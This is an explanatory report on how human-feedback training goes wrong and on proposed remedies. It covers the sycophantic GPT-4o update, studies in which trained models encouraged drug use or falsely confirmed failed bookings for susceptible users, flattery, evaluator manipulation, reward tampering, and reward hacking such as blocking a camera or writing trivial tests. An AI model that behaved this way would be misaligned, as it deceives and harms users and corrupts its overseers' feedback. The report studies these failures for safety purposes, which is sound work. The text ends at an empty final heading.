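OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

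The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That post also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as something OpenAI normally uses to shape its models, so it is unclear how much of the April signal was new.

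OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Such changes can still go wrong in combination. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. The frank answer still wins by 0.4 points if either signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if both are added. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time.

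Before the update's release, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so it could easily have the same error as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

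By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, giving testers' impressions more weight, and offering some users an early trial. It also said it was revising how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction is weighted heavily. OpenAI published both posts within days of the rollback, so they can't show how well these changes worked.

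A 2024 paper by Anthropic, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes sycophancy as a general behaviour of AI assistants, probably caused in part by people's preference for sycophantic answers.

### Different answers for susceptible users

A model may also treat users in the same A/B test differently. To study this, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users who talked to it and rated its answers. They used a training method that works with single answers marked good or bad. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

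They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-style chats, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded support for it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and were in a better mood afterwards if they did.
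- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their views.

When every simulated user gave such ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy model encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The booking model told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to put them off travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

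Not everyone who seeks help rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only 2% of the users were susceptible, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the susceptible users.

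A small minority can have this effect because a language model's answers depend on the conversation so far. If susceptible users write differently from other users, training can change the answers they get without changing the answers others get. A smaller susceptible group gives the algorithm fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change which answer that group rewards most.

The targeting was also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the scores on those tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking service, the trained model just stopped making false claims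 and tried to put people off booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can arise, but it doesn't measure how often it does in deployed products. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers. They concede that the advice chats were set up unrealistically. Whether the result applies to a real product depends on whether some of its users reward answers that harm them and whether those users' messages reveal who they are.

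### When people prefer the answer that serves them worse

Experiments suggest that the tendency to reward flattering answers extends beyond a gullible minority. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the person, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

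Researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Across all the models, AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

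According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Sycophancy therefore predated the update, and withdrawing it did not remove the problem. The 51% needs some care, though, because the human figure is zero by design, since the researchers selected posts with that verdict, and because Reddit's users can be wrong.

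Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval, on seven-point scales:

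| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving adviser more and were more willing to consult it again. Neither the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, nor being told that it came from an AI significantly changed how they judged the conflict.

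The experiments had no neutral adviser, which is an important weakness. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from that of condemnation. People preferred approval to condemnation, but they might not prefer it to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues report that a neutral condition was hard to create because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

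We can also be less certain that approval served people worse in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, by contrast, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after the advice, not whether they later made up with anyone.

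The ratings from Cheng and colleagues' participants would favour the approving replies in training. The study did not train a model on them, but the experience of Meta and OpenAI suggests that training on such ratings can change a product.

### Why the average looks good

Suppose the flood assistant serves a town where 2% of residents are so anxious about leaving home that they reward any reassurance. The other 98% mostly want accurate warnings. With invented approval rates, three policies compare as follows:

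| Policy | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns everyone accurately | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Reassures everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Reassures only the anxious | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The third policy has the highest average, 1.4 points above the honest one, so it would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two anxious residents on average, and have a 13% chance of finding none.

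Breaking the figures down by group wouldn't reveal the problem either. The anxious residents are the ones in danger, but under the third policy they are also the most satisfied, with approval up from 20% to 90%. To find the problem, the town would have to compare the advice these residents received with the flood forecast.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people in general rated the approving replies higher, so the average doesn't conceal a minority. If most residents of the town similarly preferred reassurance, approval would rise in both groups as the warnings became less accurate. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help only if people had found out by then how the advice had harmed them. A resident whose street stayed dry might still believe the reassurance was good advice, even if the assistant had ignored a one-in-five chance of a flood.

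## Can the loop change the evaluators' own standards?

A resident who often gets reassuring answers from the flood assistant may come to think that a good warning is a calm one. She might then prefer calm warnings even if she knew everything about the next flood. Her standard, the rule she uses to turn her beliefs about a trial into a rating, has changed. By contrast, full information would correct the ratings of evaluators who believe a false report.

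A changing standard also makes the intended reward ambiguous. If the resident would have scored the same trial differently in January and June, given the same facts, someone has to decide which score the assistant should aim for.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want by looking at results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who use language models at work design tests for a model's outputs. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in one sentence. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants edited, and they marked outputs as good or bad. The tool looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

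Grading outputs changed the criteria participants were using to grade them, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. One noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to decide whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. Two others first required every entity to be a proper noun, but decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most were.

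The hashtag case looks like a discovery, because the original rule didn't cover it. The proper nouns are harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to fit what the model could manage. The same doubt would arise if a flood panel first demanded a way out for every house, then after thirty reports accepted a way out for 95% of them. We couldn't tell which had happened from the panel's ratings alone.

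The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays and then have to regrade the first half.

Regrading also matters for the training loop. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling judgements from all rounds, but their simulated evaluator never changed its standard. If a real panel's criteria drift, the pooled data mixes old and new standards, and the reward model learns a compromise between them that may not match anyone's standard.

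### Grading against expectations

Evaluators' ratings can also shift while their goal stays the same, because they compare each trial with what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise).

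The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it walked badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every group saw the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The ratings of its first step were as follows:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
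| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step if it improved on the dog's usual behavior and punished the same step otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than what the dog usually does.

An algorithm that treats these ratings as a fixed reward can unlearn good behaviour. Suppose the town's assistant usually writes reports of quality 4, and the panel rates each report by how much better it is than the usual one. A report of quality 6 gets +2 and one of quality 8 gets +4. Once the assistant regularly writes reports of quality 8, they get 0. After one rating of +4 and two of 0, reports of quality 8 average 1.33, while reports of quality 6 still have their old average of +2. The algorithm then goes back to writing reports of quality 6.

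MacGlashan and colleagues produced such a reversal on a wheeled robot, using an older method called TAMER, which learns a reward from the ratings. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still in front of a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot stayed still, as intended, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove off, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying.

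Their own method, COACH, uses each rating directly as the advantage. Any positive rating strengthens the behaviour, and silence leaves it unchanged. COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the approach to deep networks.

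Side-by-side comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a general rise in the panel's expectations affects both reports equally. But a new expectation that only one report meets, such as including a map, can still affect which report the panel prefers.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a 2025 study of human subjects, compared "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for routes in a driving game with random events. The second wording was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected. It shifted their choices significantly, but towards a different pattern from the one the researchers intended, so developers who try to influence their evaluators can't be sure what the effect will be.

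### When the system chooses its judge

So far the system has not deliberately changed its evaluators' judgement. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that learns its goal while pursuing it, and that can take this learning into account when it plans.

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who aims to be a banker earns 10 points and one who aims to be a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it knows about its parents:

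| What the child knows | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Banker or doctor, 50% each | The same answer as the mother's | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
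| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the system's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts outside the system's control determine the reward function, so that asking questions can only reveal it. In the middle row, the child can't push the average towards banking. But when the parents disagree, which parent it asks still decides its career, so asking does more than reveal a fact outside its control.

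In the bottom row, the child gains 9 points by asking its mother. Suppose that asking her also reduces its score by 1 point, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking its father. But under either career's reward function, asking the mother is 1 point worse than asking the father, and the child accepts that loss in order to choose which reward function it adopts.

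The town would face this problem if the assistant could pick its own reviewer. A treasurer who mainly wants a cheap plan is easier to satisfy than a fire chief who wants two tested routes, so the assistant would gain by always sending its drafts to the treasurer.

Armstrong and colleagues prove three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.
- For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards and therefore the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.
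- With an unriggable process, the best policy never chooses something that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. With a riggable one, some relabelling of the reward functions always makes it do so.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

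The team also trained simple agents on a small grid where the parents, the money and a stethoscope stood on different squares and every step cost 0.1 points. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one:

| What the agent knows | What it learns to do | Reward it counts | Reward by the mother's answer | Uninfluenceable agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother and back, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
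| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question whose answer it could predict. Until it asks, it treats both careers as equally likely to be right, so the money is worth half of 10.

The agents in the last column aim for the career they would have ended up with under a fixed policy of going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this remedy with a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes there in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

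This remedy requires the developer to decide a lot in advance. The paper warns that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and any loop in which a panel keeps correcting the reward is such a process. The standard loop has some protection because the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains on it. The assistant therefore gets no reward in that round for influencing the next reward model. The danger is greater when persuasion and rating happen within one trial, as in a long conversation that ends with a thumbs-up.

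### Tracing the influence in a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for such incentives by drawing causal diagrams. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. In the town, two of the paths would be:

assistant's action → evacuation plan → reward

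assistant's action → panel's feedback → reward function → reward

The developer wants the assistant to earn reward along the first path. The second path allows feedback tampering, where a system inappropriately influences the feedback that trains its reward function. A system can use something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. There is therefore no such incentive without a path, though a path doesn't guarantee one.

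In the paper's running example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out. By mistake, its reward function starts by rewarding rocks. Walking past a user corrects the mistake, and walking over certain tiles lets the robot change its own rewards. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

| How the robot evaluates its options | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both |
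| By its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| By the user's true wishes, with feedback as evidence of them | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| By the reward function the user would have set under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

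The last two designs make the reward function uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term, but both have drawbacks. In the first, the developer has to specify how feedback relates to people's true wishes, and a specification that fits ordinary feedback may not fit feedback from someone the system has manipulated. The second may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Both designs also still give the system a reason to seek information, which Everitt and colleagues note it could do by forcefully interrogating the user.

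Tampering and teaching look the same in the diagram. If the assistant shows the panel an accurate flood record and the panel changes its ratings, the influence follows the same arrows as flattery would. Everitt and colleagues address this by having the designer state the conditions under which feedback counts, for example that the robot doesn't walk around the user. For a panel of people, someone would have to state which kinds of persuasion are allowed.

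### Whose standard should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should maximise when a person's reward function can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so a system that maximises the sum of his scores, each given at the time of exposure, will convert him if it has time for more than two.

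Most people would side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose the system instead teaches Bob to read flood maps, which he finds tedious until he understands them. The formal structure alone therefore doesn't determine which Bob's preferences should take priority.

They compare eight possible objectives:

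| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The one the person holds at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it permits even more influence |
| Initial reward | The one the person started with | Can lock people into old views, and can still change them |
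| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the system may not alter how standards develop | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Still permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
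| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All standards the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward can give a system a reason to change a person's standard, even though it seems like the safest choice because it scores everything by the old one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. The system does best by his original standard if it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. As a poet, he hates the life and scores it −10 at every step.

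How far ahead a system plans also matters, but no setting is safe. A system that looks only two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it favours clickbait, which wins a click now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would discourage clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF for chatbots to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have persuaded them. A reward model that a developer fits once and never updates is closer to initial reward. The town has to choose between updating its reward model and leaving it fixed. Refitting the model every month corrects its errors, but also adopts whatever standard the panel has that month. If the assistant helped to form that standard, the panel may ask for more of what the assistant already provides.

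ParetoUD tries to get round the choice. It accepts a policy only if every standard the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the acceptable policies, it then picks one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. With invented scores for the town's assistant:

| Policy | Panel's original standard | Panel's changed standard |
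| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Writes clearer reports | +3 | +2 |
| Persuades the panel that second routes are wasteful | −5 | +6 |
| Teaches the panel to read flood models | −1 | +6 |

The rule allows clearer reports and blocks the campaign against second routes. It also blocks the lessons, because the panel originally thought they were a slight waste of time. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction.

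These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows all the standards a person might adopt and how the system's actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their point, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count.

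### Telling learning from manipulation

One reply is to accept only changes that come from learning. A panel member who reads the flood record and then insists on a second route has the same basic aim but knows more about how to achieve it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that informed preferences can handle such cases, but argues that they don't help with genuine changes of value. If the panel comes to care more about keeping families together than about speed, its new preference is no better informed than the old one.

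Another possibility is to ask people whether they approve of how they changed. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar test to classify real conversations with AI assistants. It counts a shift in someone's value judgements as a distortion if the AI caused it and the person doesn't endorse it, or if it conflicts with their authentic values. It adds that some shifts are appropriate, because people refine their values through reflection and dialogue.

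Approval is a weak test if the system can also influence what people approve of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that convinces its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion. Those users would then report no manipulation, so the paper concludes that people's opinions can't fully determine what counts as manipulation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't notice when an AI shifts their judgement. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated the options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI agent. Among those who talked to manipulative agents, ratings of the best option fell and ratings of harmful options rose. Yet participants rated the manipulative agents about as highly as the neutral one. The researchers had set these agents up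 to manipulate, so the study doesn't measure how often training on human ratings produces manipulative agents.

Judging the system's methods avoids relying on the person's approval. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants partly on whether they avoid manipulating users' values. It deducts 5 points for directly pressuring users to abandon a stated value and 3 for subtler tactics, including counterarguments the user didn't ask for. A separate test deducts 7 points for leaving a user's factual error unmentioned. This division works when facts and values are easy to separate. But a panel member who says that second routes aren't worth the money is stating a value that may rest on a mistake about how often the bridge floods. An assistant could lose points on the values test for raising the issue, or on the factual test for staying silent.

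*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Where preferences aren't directly observable, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. The town could show its panel the same two old reports every month, and do the same with a similar panel that doesn't use the assistant. If support for the two-route plan fell from 70% to 55% in the first panel and from 70% to 66% in the second, the assistant would probably account for about 11 points of the first panel's drop. The town would still have to find out whether the assistant had worn members down or taught them that the second road floods first.

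## Which changes to the evaluation help?

Refitting the reward model, limiting how far the policy moves and combining several reward models can each make the proxy reward predict the panel's ratings better, but they don't improve the ratings themselves. To improve the ratings, a developer has to change when people judge, what they judge, what else earns reward, or who helps them judge. The developer also needs a way to notice when high scores no longer indicate good work.

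### Judging after the consequences

A resident who rates flood advice before the flood arrives is rating how she expects the advice to turn out, and that expectation comes mostly from the assistant. The reward therefore encourages overly optimistic forecasts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked for a judgement only after showing the evaluator what happened when someone followed the advice. They used a language model to simulate the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and might hurt people.

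In their main experiment the assistant advises shoppers:

1. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three models, but the customer can't.
2. After talking to the assistant, the customer buys one of the three or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature the customer wanted.
4. The evaluator compares two such interactions and picks the better one.

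A 70-billion-parameter language model played the customer, the simulator and the evaluator, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. A second assistant learned from judgements made before step 3, as in ordinary RLHF.

The team then measured how well each assistant served its customers. A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable model divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have done scored 0.67. In a study with 200 people, the two assistants compared as follows:

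| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, customers were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so a thumbs-up button would not have revealed the problem. The study was artificial, since participants received a requirement instead of bringing their own, read replies written in advance and did not actually own the television. The outcome was also much easier to simulate than a flood, because it depended only on whether a product had a listed feature.

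### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, provided it never sees the conversation, because the assistant then can't improve the simulated television by what it says. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which was less accurate. The benefit to the customer was −0.71 with immediate judgements, 0.18 with the large simulator and 0.12 with the assistant's own model, so the weaker simulator kept 93% of the improvement.

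The argument covers attempts to persuade the evaluator to expect better results than it will get, but not a simulator that consistently overrates certain choices. Suppose the north bridge never floods in the town's simulator. The assistant can't persuade the simulator, but it can recommend the bridge, and every plan that does so will turn out well in simulation. If the simulator is the assistant's own model, the two are also likely to share mistakes. An assistant that wrongly predicts that the bridge will be safe would recommend it and then simulate a safe crossing.

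A simulation also has to run long enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps can distort the comparison of two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60 after 50 steps. Goals that depend on the distant future therefore need very long simulations. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple query to a language model may not capture complicated chains of events.

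### Judging trials that never happened

A panel can also judge invented trials before the system acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first fit a model of how the environment responds to actions. A program then searches this model for hypothetical behaviour, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and the system then acts on what the reward model has learned.

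The program looks for four kinds of behaviour. Each has an equivalent in the town:

- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes anything the reward model overrates, such as a report with five maps.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which checks whether the reward model recognises danger, such as buses driving into the water.
- Behaviour on which several reward models disagree most.
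- Behaviour least like anything the person has already judged.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. It started near one corner during training and at the opposite corner in the test. Trials from the training corner rarely came near the trap, so reward models fitted to them never learned about it, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. When the reward model was fitted to invented trials, it identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. The search for high predicted rewards also revealed that the reward model had at first predicted higher rewards the further the agent went past the goal. Labels on those positions corrected the mistake.

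Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour their method, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, invented trials did no better than real ones, and sometimes did worse. The method is useful for situations that ordinary trials miss.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with people. An agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to supply data for the model of the environment. Judging the invented clips took only another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment.

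Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 even in its best case. With the new method, all the falls during training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. But the agent collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. The team also had to program a bonus for eating an apple, because the curves rewarded closeness to apples and an agent could have earned reward by standing next to one.

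In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and collected few apples. Only agents trained on invented trials could do the task, because contractors had marked going near the blocks as bad.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a model of the environment, and Rahtz and colleagues can't say how their 160 hours would translate to a real task such as loading a dishwasher. The method also assumes that people recognise danger when they see it. Invented trials may make this easier, because the developer can show the panel everything that happens in them. For example, a panel that would miss the flooded bridge in a two-page report could watch the bridge flood in an invented trial.

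### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. A system can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes a high score possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. An overseer estimates how useful a step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to, and this estimate is called the approval. The credit for the first step changes as follows:

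ordinary training: reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

step approval: reward 1 + approval 1

In a simple simulated world, an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 per step, and a camera ended the trial when it detected a box in the hole. The agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. If the intended route takes 10 steps, it earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the trick takes 25, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so ordinary training favours the trick. With step approval, blocking the camera loses 0.01 points and earns no approval, and the 2 points that come later don't count towards the reward for blocking it. The agent trained this way pushed a single box into the hole, while agents whose training counted enough of the later rewards learned to block the camera.

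The researchers also trained a language model to write ten tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with step approval, but its programs did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. The researchers used the same rewards to train both models, and the pattern appeared over ten runs of each. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have influenced what it learned.

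Step approval doesn't help when one step is enough to fool the overseer. The programming model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. A chatbot that flatters a user in one reply gains just as much with step approval as without it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step.

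The method has another drawback: a system can't learn strategies whose value its overseer doesn't see. The January 2025 paper on the method gives the example of a move by the program AlphaGo that baffled top Go players and later turned out to be brilliant. The paper advises against using the method on the systems of that time and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Should evaluators see the outcome?

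Unlike hindsight feedback, which shows evaluators the outcome, step approval deliberately withholds it. An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues gives a reason for withholding it. A model wrote summaries of loan applications that left out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Under ordinary training, nationality still influenced the decisions through the wording of the summaries. With step approval it didn't, and the model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

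The team then had a frozen copy of the model finish the case after each summary, and used the score for that outcome as the summary's approval. Nationality influenced the decisions again, even though each step still received credit only for itself. Farquhar and colleagues see this as evidence against hindsight feedback. They expect approval without outcomes, combined with other remedies for single-step tricks, to be safer for future systems.

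Whether hindsight or step approval works better depends on the trial. When a resident asks whether she has to leave, the trial is a single answer, so there is no later step to set up. People overrate comforting answers, and hindsight could correct that mistake, whereas approval without outcomes would repeat it. When the assistant runs forty scenarios and drops some routes as it goes, hindsight would reward any sequence that ended well in simulation, including one that worked only because of a fault in the simulator. The town could reasonably use hindsight for advice to residents and step approval for planning.

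### A separate reward for admitting faults

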